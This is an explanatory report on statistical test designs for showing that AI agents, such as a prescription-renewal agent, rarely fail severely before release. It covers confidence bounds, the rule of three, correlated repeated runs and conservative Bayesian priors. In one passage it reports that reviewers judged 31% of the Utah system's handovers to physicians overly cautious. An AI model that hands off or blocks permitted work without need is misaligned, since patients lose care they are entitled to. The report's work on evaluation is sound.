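# Statistical designs for showing that AI agents rarely fail before they are deployed

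## What has to be shown before an AI agent is released

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as sending messages, buying goods, driving or prescribing, rather than only answering questions. Because it acts, some of its mistakes do harm before anyone can correct them. Before many people use it, whoever decides on its release needs to know how often it fails badly. Drug and medical-device regulators have faced this problem for decades, because a medicine that kills one patient in 10,000 will most likely kill nobody in a trial of 1,000. They have developed statistical designs to deal with it, and some of these could also be used for AI agents.

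Average scores are a poor guide to whether an agent rarely fails severely. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) includes Doctronic's proposal, which cites a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits in which the system's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The score would be the same whether the four mismatches were all harmless or would all have killed the patient. Also, a system that fails severely once in 1,000 cases has a 61% chance of getting through 500 cases without a severe failure.

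### An agent that renews prescriptions

Suppose a company wants to release an agent that renews repeat prescriptions, and that clinicians doing the same work make one severe error per 10,000 renewals. This figure is invented to make the calculations easy to follow.

Utah's pilot is a close real-world counterpart. Doctronic's system can renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has already prescribed them. Under the agreement, physicians check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy. They then check a sample of 5–10% each month. By October 2026, the state's experiment had grown to four companies (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

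Before anyone tests the invented agent, the testers have to settle what they are counting. One workable set of choices looks like this:

| What to fix | Choice for the renewal agent |
|---|---|
| Severe failure (the rare, harmful event) | A renewal that good practice ruled out and that causes a death or a hospital admission within 90 days |
| Exposure (the activity in which a failure could occur) | One renewal of one drug for one patient |
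| Conditions of use | Adults with chronic conditions, an agreed list of drugs, and requests as they come in |
| Comparator | Clinicians who handle the same kind of requests, with one severe failure per 10,000 renewals |
| Judges | Physicians from outside the company who do not know whether a person or the agent decided |

Each line involves a decision that is easy to miss and can change the verdict. For exposure, the decision is which unit to count. Utah's agreement counts patients, but patients who renew one drug often come straight back for a second or a third, according to Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. So 250 patients may mean many more than 250 renewals, and those renewals are not independent evidence, because if the agent misses one patient's kidney disease, it may get all three drugs wrong.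 The length of a renewal also matters. At one severe failure per 10,000 renewals, a patient on 30-day renewals has about three times the yearly risk of a patient on 90-day renewals.

The mix of drugs matters more. Utah's original list included melatonin and vitamin E alongside flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause dangerous bleeding. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed taking flecainide off the list and screening patients for signs of bleeding before each renewal of a blood thinner. Suppose the invented agent fails severely in 10 of every 10,000 blood-thinner renewals and never with other drugs. If blood thinners make up 5% of the test but 20% of real requests, the agent's overall rate is 0.5 per 10,000 in the test, half the clinicians' rate, and 2 per 10,000 in use, twice the clinicians' rate. A tester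 who applies the first figure to real use is making a transport assumption, which is that failure rates are no higher in use than in the test.

The standard also depends on which clinicians the agent is compared with. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy noted that pharmacists in most states may issue some emergency refills on the dispensing history alone. In ordinary primary care, a covering clinician often clears a queue of requests with little individual review. A family doctor with recent blood tests to consult sets a much higher standard than either. The office argued that requiring Doctronic to obtain full health records would hold it to a standard that several conventional channels do not meet. It also conceded that these channels are not interchangeable, since a pharmacist or an emergency doctor meets the patient, and that missing information does the most harm in chronic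 disease, which is what the pilot covers.

Reviewers' mistakes can also distort the measured failure rate. Over the pilot's first five months, Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews. Fierce Healthcare reported that the first reviewer agreed with 91% of the renewals that the system recommended and asked for more information on the rest. A second physician usually thought that request unnecessary, and at least one of the two approved 97%. Disagreement on that scale is normal among doctors, but it is far larger than a failure rate of one in 10,000. If the invented agent failed at the clinicians' rate and reviewers mistook one harmless renewal in 1,000 for a severe failure, they would report about ten false failures for every real one. Reviewers who overlook half of the real failures make the agent look twice as safe as it is. A narrow definition of severe failure and independent judges both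 help with these problems. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (March 2026) found no plans for independent evaluation after deployment. The state has since started an independent review.

### The estimand

In a drug trial, the estimand is the exact quantity that the trial sets out to estimate. The FDA asks companies to define it before they design the trial, so that they do not choose the question to fit the data they happen to have. This guidance, *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), is the American edition of the international guideline ICH E9(R1). The definition specifies the treatments compared, the population, the outcome recorded for each patient and the summary figure that compares the groups. The guidance covers safety as well as benefits, and it applies to trials with no comparison group. For the renewal agent, the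 estimand could be the difference in severe failures per 10,000 renewals between the agent and clinicians, if both handled the same requests.

The guideline's most useful idea for AI agents is the intercurrent event, which is something that happens after treatment starts and either changes what the measurement means or prevents it. One example is a patient who adds a second drug halfway through a trial. For a renewal agent, the obvious example is handing a request over to a physician. Testers can count whatever happens to the patient, whether or not the agent hands the request over, which the FDA calls a treatment policy strategy. The result then describes the agent together with its human backup. Testers can instead use a hypothetical strategy, which estimates what would have happened had no physician been there. This is closer to what a company planning full automation needs to know, but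 someone has to judge what harm would have occurred.

The failure rate also depends on whether handovers are counted. Utah's system passed 28% of cases to a physician. If the invented agent did the same, it would complete 7,200 of every 10,000 requests itself. One severe failure among those 7,200 would be a rate of 1 per 10,000 requests, which matches the clinicians' rate, or about 1.4 per 10,000 completed renewals, which is almost 40% higher. Either denominator is defensible if the company chooses it before seeing the results.

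The tests must also apply to a fixed version of the agent, meaning one combination of model, instructions, tools and settings. Changing any of these makes a new version. When Utah's reviewers judged 31% of the handovers overly cautious, Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That may well be good for patients, but it would produce a new version that handles cases the old one handed over, and the old results would not automatically apply to it. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reported that the health-policy scholar Michelle Mello has warned of such "scope creep", in which a vendor may be able to change a tool substantially after an institution has accepted it, with less scrutiny than the tool faced at the start.

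### Confidence bounds and the burden of proof

The number of failures in a test can only narrow down the true failure rate. The upper confidence bound is the highest failure rate that the test results do not rule out at a stated confidence level, usually 95%. Suppose the hypothetical agent completes 250 renewals without a severe failure. An agent that fails severely once in every 84 renewals, on average, would have about a 5% chance of doing the same. The 95% bound is therefore about 1.2%, or 120 failures per 10,000 renewals, compared with the assumed rate of 1 per 10,000 for clinicians.

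A tester can make two errors, passing an agent that fails too often or rejecting one that is safe enough. The first is false certification, which means passing an agent whose true failure rate is above the permitted limit. Statisticians call its probability the type I error rate of the test. If the tester passes an agent only when its 95% bound lies below the limit, that probability is at most 5%. The test's power is the probability that an agent that is safe enough passes. For a given amount of testing, making false certification less likely also reduces power. If the limit is set at the clinicians' rate of one per 10,000, an agent exactly as safe as the clinicians will fail the test at least 95% of the time. For an agent to have a fair chance of passing, it must be considerably safer than the limit, or the limit must be somewhat above the human rate. Drug regulators call the gap between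 such a limit and the existing rate a noninferiority margin, the largest amount by which a new treatment may be worse than the existing one and still pass.

Safety testers start from the assumption that the agent's failure rate is at or above the limit, and the company has to produce enough evidence to reject that assumption. The usual statistical test instead assumes there is no difference and looks for evidence against that. A safety test designed this way would presume the agent safe until a severe failure turned up, so an unsafe agent would be more likely to pass a smaller test. An agent that fails once per 1,000 renewals, ten times as often as the clinicians, would pass a test of 250 renewals 78% of the time and a test of 50 renewals 95% of the time. When the burden of proof is on the company, too little evidence blocks release, so a company with a safe agent has a reason to pay for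 a bigger test.

The objection to this is that delaying release also leads to deaths. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cited an estimate that links about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed, and argued that an analysis of a new way to renew prescriptions must weigh the harm that easier access prevents. A renewal agent could prevent only some of those deaths. Pavelle himself attributed about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, and he included patients who cannot afford the drug. The argument is a good reason to set a higher limit on the failure rate, or to allow supervised use while evidence accumulates, but it is not evidence that the failure rate is low. The office itself wrote that the safety of AI renewals in real use "currently cannot be characterized with confidence", partly because nobody knows how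 the people who choose the service differ from other patients.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Readers can take any of three claims to mean that an agent is safe: that no failure was seen, that the failure rate is below a limit, or that the agent is no worse than people. These claims need very different evidence.

A clean record, meaning a test in which no severe failure was seen, describes only past performance. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that there had been no serious safety incidents, but that it was too early for firm conclusions. The office was right to be cautious, because a licensed practitioner was still authorizing every request, so the record reflects the combined performance of the system and its checkers. A harm would also appear in the record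 only if somebody noticed it, traced it to a renewal and reported it.

To claim that the failure rate is below a limit, the company needs to state the limit, count the exposures and show that the upper confidence bound on the rate is below the limit. A report of "no serious incidents" does none of this. If the company also gave the number of renewals and some assurance that reviewers would have caught a failure, a statistician could at least calculate the bound.

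Showing that an agent is no worse than people requires a human baseline, which is the rate of the same severe failure when people do the same tasks under the same conditions. The invented example gives that rate, but in practice someone has to measure it, and a rate of one in 10,000 is as hard to measure in clinicians as in software. An agent can also meet a fixed limit and still be worse than people. If the limit is 5 severe failures per 10,000 and clinicians' rate is 1, an agent with a rate of 3 meets the limit but causes three times as many severe failures as clinicians do. If clinicians' rate were 20, an agent with a rate of 10 would exceed the limit even though it would halve the number of severe failures.

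In its proposal, Doctronic concluded directly from the 500 telehealth visits that its system can match human providers' decision-making. But agreement with clinicians shows only that the system's decisions resemble theirs. An agent would score 100% if it copied every clinician's mistakes, and would lose a point for each one it caught. When the two diagnoses differed in the same study, expert reviewers preferred Doctronic's in 36.1% of cases, so the mismatches were clearly not all errors by the AI. How often the system would renew a drug that puts someone in hospital is a separate question, which urgent-care visits were not suited to answering.

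### What current rules ask for

California's SB 53, which regulates the most capable "frontier" AI models, sets no maximum failure rate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an approach in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. According to the website TensorFeed, SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

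OpenAI's documents follow the same pattern. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy models above a "High" capability threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". An internal advisory group makes recommendations on the safeguards, and the company's leaders decide. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, highlights alignment work, sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment), safeguards that block harmful use, and monitoring. These measures may all lower the failure rate, but none of them sets a limit on it.

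The numbers that do appear describe the size of a harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts a risk as systemic if a single incident could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in property damage, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. This partly defines a severe failure but does not specify how often one may happen. In September 2026 the company called safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a risk is acceptable, an "aspirational north star" for training its models. OpenAI acknowledged in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

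Utah's agreement is closer to a test protocol than any of these. It lists the benchmarks to report, including the share of requests that the system approves and how often physicians agree with it, and contains a promise of "clinical equivalency" with ordinary care. But it sets no passing score for any benchmark. It defines the review phases by number of patients, 250 and then 1,000, and doesn't state a failure rate that the system must beat to advance.

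## How many failure-free tests a low failure rate requires

Suppose a regulator did set a limit, requiring the renewal agent's severe failure rate to be below the clinicians' one per 10,000. The simplest test is to give the agent a fixed number of renewals and pass it only if none ends in a severe failure. The test has to include enough renewals that an agent whose failure rate is at or above the limit would be unlikely to pass by luck.

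### The rule of three

An agent that fails severely with probability p on each renewal gets through one renewal safely with probability 1 − p. If the renewals are independent of each other, it gets through n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants an agent exactly at the limit to have only a 5% chance of a clean record, so the test needs the n that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3, and the denominator is almost exactly −p when p is small, so n is about 3/p. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, the agent needs about 30,000 failure-free renewals. Kaur (2026) gives the exact figure as 29,956 in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

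After n failure-free tests, the same formula puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate at about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Raising the confidence level to 99% changes the 3 to 4.6 and increases the number of test renewals required from 30,000 to 46,000. This number doesn't depend on how many people will eventually use the agent. At 95% confidence, a service that handles 10 million renewals a year needs the same 30,000 tests as one that handles 100,000, although a failure rate of one in 10,000 would mean 1,000 severe failures a year in the larger service and 10 in the smaller.

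Most AI safety tests are far smaller than this. Kaur looked at eight widely used test suites, and the largest has 2,100 questions. AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests, has 520. If a model handles all 520 safely, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1 in 174. A model that fails once in 10,000 requests would have a 95% chance of handling all 520 safely.

Developers' own tests are sometimes larger, but a result of zero failures can still be hard to interpret. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, cite a study in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini never misgraded in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 930. They also cite the safety report for GPT-6 Astra, which gives one failure rate as 0.0%. They write that "Zero is not a rate" and illustrate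 this with an experiment in which they trained a small open model to write code that compares secret passwords without leaking information about them. In 2,000 runs each, the original and the retrained model typically had no failures. It took a few hundred thousand runs to show that the training had made failures rarer.

The usual error bars make this worse because they estimate uncertainty from the spread of the results. A perfect score has no spread, so its error bar has zero width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found this on a real 20-question test of how well models use tools. A reader would take the result as certain, even though the true failure rate could be as high as about 14% (using the exact formula, which is slightly more accurate than the rule of three, 3/n, for so few questions).

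### Allowing for some failures

A test that permits no failures rejects many good agents. An agent with half the permitted rate would average 1.5 severe failures in 30,000 renewals and would pass only 22% of the time. Even an agent with a tenth of the permitted rate would pass 74% of the time.

The tester can permit a few failures if the test is longer. For rare, independent events, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of each count when the average is known. If the average is 4.74, there is a 5% chance of seeing one failure or none. An agent that fails at the limit of 1 in 10,000 averages 4.74 failures in 47,400 renewals, so a test that permits one failure must include 47,400 renewals. The other rows of the table come from the same calculation.

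| Severe failures permitted | Renewals in the test | Chance of passing at half the permitted rate | Chance of passing at a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 77,500 | 46% | 99% |
| 12 | 194,000 | 82% | Over 99% |

Which test is worth running depends on the failure rate the company expects from its agent. If it expects a tenth of the permitted rate, another 17,400 renewals cut the risk of a wrongful rejection from 26% to 8%. If it expects half the permitted rate, it needs nearly 200,000 renewals to have a good chance of passing. At 100 renewals a day, the shortest test would take ten months and the longest more than five years. Each test would need another 90 days to see whether the last patients end up in hospital.

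The company has to choose its row before the test starts. Suppose it plans for no failures but, after seeing one, extends the test to 47,400 renewals and passes the agent if it sees no more. An agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would have a 7.6% overall chance of passing, instead of 5%, because it gets two attempts.

A clean record is also weak evidence about how far an agent's failure rate is below the limit. An agent that fails at half the permitted rate is only about 4.5 times as likely to complete 30,000 renewals without a failure as an agent at the limit. On Kaur's figures, the company would need about 46,000 clean renewals to raise that ratio to 10, and about 92,000 to raise it to 100.

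### How far driverless cars would have to drive

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock (2016). They worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The table gives their results, with the time 100 cars would take, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. The last column gives the results of the same formulas for the renewal agent.

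| What the test should show | Miles | Years for 100 cars | Renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than people's, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 12.5 | 30,000 |
| What the rate is, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 | 960,000 |
| The rate is 20% lower than people's (50% power) | 5 billion | 225 | 540,000 |
| The rate is 20% lower than people's (80% power) | 11 billion | 518 | 1.24 million |

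The 8.8 billion miles is the distance over which about 96 deaths would be expected, the number needed for that precision. At 5 billion miles, cars that really are 20% safer would have only an even chance of showing it. Kalra and Paddock put the distance for an 80% chance at 11 billion miles. Halving the difference in safety roughly quadruples the required distance, so a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

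Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove by test-driving before release that their cars were safe enough in terms of deaths. More common outcomes are much easier to test. To show that they match the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the cars would need to drive 3.9 million miles without an injury, which the same fleet could do in two months. Kalra and Paddock also noted that they treated the human death rate as known exactly. It is an estimate and had fallen from 1.73 in 1994, so a fair comparison would need even more miles. They added that a regulator willing to accept cars slightly worse than people could require fewer miles if the cars were in fact better than people.

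Their assumption of 100 cars now looks dated, since Waymo alone runs a far larger fleet. But the formulas haven't changed, and the objections to the study are mostly about what it counts. An article on the website Driverless Future made several of these:

- **Deaths or crashes.** Kalra and Paddock counted deaths, but one crash can kill several people for reasons unrelated to the driver. This is a fair criticism, although counting fatal crashes instead raises the 275 million miles to 291 million.
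- **Miles.** Interstate highways carry about a quarter of American traffic but have only about 12% of fatal accidents, so a company could collect easy miles there. This is the same problem as testing the renewal agent mostly on vitamins. It calls for a better mix of roads, and does nothing to shorten the test.
- **Less serious crashes.** A car that avoids ordinary crashes better than people do probably avoids fatal ones too. Testers could therefore learn a lot from injury crashes, for which the article calculates 5.4 million miles.
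- **Repairs.** When one car crashes, the developer can correct the software in every car, so the failure rate should fall over time.
- **Delay.** People go on dying in ordinary cars while regulators wait for evidence.

The argument about less serious crashes matters most because it could cut the test by a factor of 50. It depends on the two kinds of crash being linked in machines as they are in people, which the article calls plausible but does not show. A renewal agent might make fewer small mistakes than clinicians and still miss the same dangerous drug interaction every time. The weakness in the argument about repairs is that a corrected system is a new version, and the repair may introduce a fault.

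### Older limits for software

Flight-control engineers have worked with failure rates far lower than one in 10,000. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA considered software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, it would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies day and night would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

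Butler and Finelli also examined the usual ways of avoiding such a long test, one of which is to extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed its first bug and on 0.08% after they removed its sixth. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight requirement, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

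Another method is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to find the same things difficult. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A company that uses a second AI model to check its renewal agent should expect the same problem, because two models trained on similar data may well miss the same interaction.

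Butler and Finelli thought testers could handle only slow systems that can be tested quickly. If a program receives one input a day in use but a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to 1.32 years. Many AI agents are in this position, since a company can run thousands of simulated renewals at once. The difficulty is judging the results. Butler and Finelli noted that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. A faster computer also will not shorten the 90 days needed to find out whether a real patient is admitted to hospital.

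Testers can also use a failure-free record to predict future failures. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and then watches it run for t hours without failing. The observer should give it a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing, and a t/(t + s) chance of running for another s hours. By the same reasoning, an agent that has handled 30,000 renewals without a severe failure has a 50% chance of at least one in the next 30,000. If the service handles a million renewals a year, the chance of at least one severe failure in the first year is 97%. This is consistent with the rule of three, which gives the same observer's 95% bound on the failure rate.

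To predict much more than this, the observer needs good reasons for confidence before the test. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of someone who tests a program for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it will probably run for a million hours without failing. That person must have believed roughly that before the test. Earlier evidence can sometimes justify such a belief, and methods such as conservative Bayesian inference limit how much weight that evidence gets.

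Littlewood and Strigini also found that longer testing and repair brings diminishing returns, because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In tests of a military-style command and control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the expected time to the next failure, and the ratio had risen to 70 after 130 failures.

Faster computers have since made some of these tests practical. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that engineers could now simulate very long tests, but that this raised new doubts about whether the simulator and the program that marks the answers were reliable. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses, below which nobody could demonstrate reliability. What testers can show depends on the system and on how much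 testing they can do. Demonstrating a failure rate below one in 10,000 renewals is expensive but feasible, while demonstrating a rate below one in a billion would take 3 billion renewals without a failure.

### What drug regulators accept

Drug regulators also ask for far fewer than 30,000 patients. Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on a common standard, the ICH E1 guideline, whose European edition is the European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995). It covers drugs that people take for more than six months to treat conditions that are not life-threatening. Companies are expected to have given such a drug to about 1,500 people in total, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year.

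If none of 1,500 people has a particular side effect, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 500 on its rate. A side effect that kills one patient in 1,000 has a 22% chance of not appearing in a group that size, and one that kills one in 10,000 has an 86% chance. For harms that take a year to develop, the 100 long-term patients can rule out only rates above about 3%. The guideline states that companies are not expected to describe side effects rarer than about 1 in 1,000 before approval.

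Regulators accept these gaps partly for practical reasons, partly because most side effects first appear within a few months, and partly because they expect to learn more after approval. Japan accepted as few as 500 patients because it required companies to monitor the drug once it was on sale. The standard therefore leaves the search for rare harms until after approval, and it is not evidence that 1,500 people are enough to rule them out.

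The guideline also lists cases that require more patients, such as when similar drugs have caused a specific serious harm, or when the benefit is small, uncertain, or limited to a few of the people who take the drug. A renewal agent could be an example of the second case, since many of its users could get the same prescription from a clinician, although those who would otherwise go without their medicine have much more to gain.

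Utah's pilot is close in scale to the drug standard. If none of the 1,250 patients in its full-review phases came to serious harm, the upper bound on the rate of serious harm would be about 1 in 417 patients. That result would reasonably support cautious wider use with monitoring, but it could not show that the system matches clinicians who make one severe error in 10,000 renewals.

### Repeated runs of the same case

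All the figures so far assume independent tests, but AI testers often write a few hundred cases and run each one many times. Language models choose their words partly at random, so runs of the same case can turn out differently, but they are not independent because they share whatever makes the case easy or hard.

Suppose the company writes 300 patient cases and runs each 100 times, for a total of 30,000 runs. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the runs of one case are. It is 0 if the runs are independent and 1 if they always agree. For a rare failure, a correlation of 0.1 means that when the agent fails in one run of a case, it fails in about 10% of the other runs of that case.

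Testers can allow for this by dividing the number of runs by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per case. The statistician Leslie Kish developed the design effect for surveys, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to AI. Here it is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so the 30,000 runs carry about as much information as 2,750 independent ones.

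| Correlation within a case | Equivalent independent runs | 95% bound after a clean record, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 15,100 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2,750 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 590 | 50 |
| 1 | 300 | 100 |

These bounds are approximate because the design effect measures how much clustering increases the error of an average, and it is less exact for rare events. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each case its own failure rate. With a correlation of 0.1, that model puts the bound at about 4.4 per 10,000, which is lower than 11 but still more than four times the limit. An agent exactly at the limit would have a 50% chance of completing the test without a failure, although the test was meant to keep that chance to 5%.

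Real correlations can be much higher than 0.1. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran AI agents up to 64 times on each question and found correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, and 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests finding and combining information. Results on different questions can also be correlated. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test about maintaining industrial equipment, each underlying rule produced about 45 questions, and the correlation between questions from the same rule averaged 0.9 across 30 models. The whole test therefore gave only as much information as about 130 independent questions, and accounting for the correlation raised the margin of error on a typical score from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

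Those correlations are for ordinary wrong answers, and the correlation for severe failures may be higher or lower. It cannot be estimated from a test with no failures, so the company has to assume a value or use one estimated from more common mistakes. Clustered standard errors, a popular correction for related questions, do not help either. Bowyer and colleagues found them unreliable in small tests, and like ordinary standard errors, they are zero when the score is perfect.

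Companies also need to say what they counted. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic, which reported that Claude 2, an early version of its model, gave harmful answers to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore can't work out how often a user would receive a harmful answer.

The best remedy is to write more cases and repeat each one less often. Mustahsan and colleagues calculated that, with 400 runs in total and typical differences between tasks, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each. The ideal test of the renewal agent would run 30,000 different requests once each, drawn at random from those that real patients make. A single flaw in how the agent handles kidney disease could still affect hundreds of patients, but a random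 sample would include those patients about as often as they occur in use.

More varied cases also help testers find failures they had not thought to look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to bound the chance that the next run will produce a new kind of failure. It builds on a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 for estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist sees will belong to a new species. The estimate is the number of species seen exactly once, divided by the number of animals seen. If 1,000 test sessions turned up 20 kinds of failure that each occurred once, the estimated chance of a new kind in the next session would be about 2%.

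Li and colleagues' version gives an upper bound that developers can check after every session, and on records of real coding agents it was tighter than simpler bounds based on Good's method. Someone still has to decide which failures count as the same kind. The renewal agent's definition of a severe failure covers any bad renewal that puts a patient in hospital, whatever the cause. Because it doesn't cover sending a patient's medical records to a stranger, even a large number of clean renewals would not show that such leaks are rare.

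## Using earlier evidence to shorten the test

The 30,000-renewal test uses no earlier evidence about the agent. But a company has usually tested the agent's parts, run simulations and put checks around the model, and Bayesian statistics can count that evidence. The assessor uses it to choose a prior, a probability distribution showing how plausible each failure rate is before the test. Bayes' theorem then weights each rate by the chance that an agent with that rate would have produced the test results. The result, called the posterior distribution, gives the probability that the agent's failure rate is below the limit. A classical test shows only that an agent at the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record.

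The choice of prior matters a great deal when an agent never fails in testing, but hardly at all when it fails many times. Statisticians often use two priors meant to express no opinion: the uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, and the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1. To reach a 95% probability that the renewal agent's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, an assessor needs about 30,000 renewals without a failure under the uniform prior and 19,200 under the Jeffreys prior. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) compared the two priors for driverless cars. The required distances differed by about 18% if the cars had caused one death, and by 1% if they had caused 43.

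### The least favourable prior

Few assessors could justify a complete distribution. If they choose a convenient one, they add assumptions that they have no evidence for. Conservative Bayesian inference, which goes back to Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, asks for much less:

1. The assessor chooses a target failure rate, ε, that is better than the permitted limit, p, and states a probability, θ, that the agent meets the target. An example is "I am 90% confident that this agent fails severely at most once in a million renewals."
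2. The assessor considers every prior that fits this statement. Some spread the remaining 10% over terrible agents, and others put it on agents that only just miss the target.
3. For each of these priors, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the failure rate is within the limit, given the test results.
4. The assessor reports the lowest of these probabilities.

Zhao and colleagues proved that the lowest probability always comes from a prior with only two possible failure rates. After a clean record, these are the target itself, with probability θ, and a rate just above the limit, with probability 1 − θ. A much worse agent would probably have failed during the test, so the agent that is hardest to rule out is one barely over the limit. After n clean renewals, the probability that the agent is within the limit is at least

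θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

To reach a confidence level c, the tester therefore needs approximately

n = ln[c(1 − θ) / θ(1 − c)] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues applied this to RAND's question of whether driverless cars kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence that they are at least as safe. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million, and the classical method requires 275 million. The table also includes an assessor who starts out 50% confident, and shows the same formula's results for the renewal agent with two targets.

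| Confidence before the test | Miles | Renewals, if the target is 1 in a million | Renewals, if the target is 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million | 7,500 | 14,900 |
| 50% | 273 million | 29,700 | 58,900 |
| 10% | 476 million | 51,900 | 102,800 |
| Classical test | 275 million | 30,000 | 30,000 |

Some prior evidence can make the test longer than it would be with none. An assessor who is 90% confident starts with odds of 9 to 1 in the agent's favour and needs 19 to 1, so the test has to roughly double the odds. One who is 10% confident starts at 1 to 9, so the test has to multiply the odds by 171. Each clean renewal multiplies them by only about 1.0001. The classical test uses no starting odds and requires about as much testing as a prior confidence of 50%. The second target makes the test longer because an agent at half the limit is harder to distinguish from one just above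 it.

An assessor who starts 95% confident doesn't need to test. No number of tests without a failure can show that the failure rate is below the target, because the assessor gave no reason to believe it is lower.

The shorter test is also much easier for a bad agent to pass. An agent just above the limit has a 47% chance of completing 7,500 renewals without a severe failure, compared with 5% for the full 30,000. Suppose 1,000 agents take the shorter test, of which 900 meet the one-in-a-million target and 100 are just above the limit. About 893 of the good agents and 47 of the bad ones would pass, so 5% of the agents that pass would be bad, as intended. But if only half met the target and the rest were just above the limit, 32% of those that pass would be bad. The shorter test relies on the assessor's opinion in place of about 22,400 renewals, which puts patients at risk if that opinion is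 wrong.

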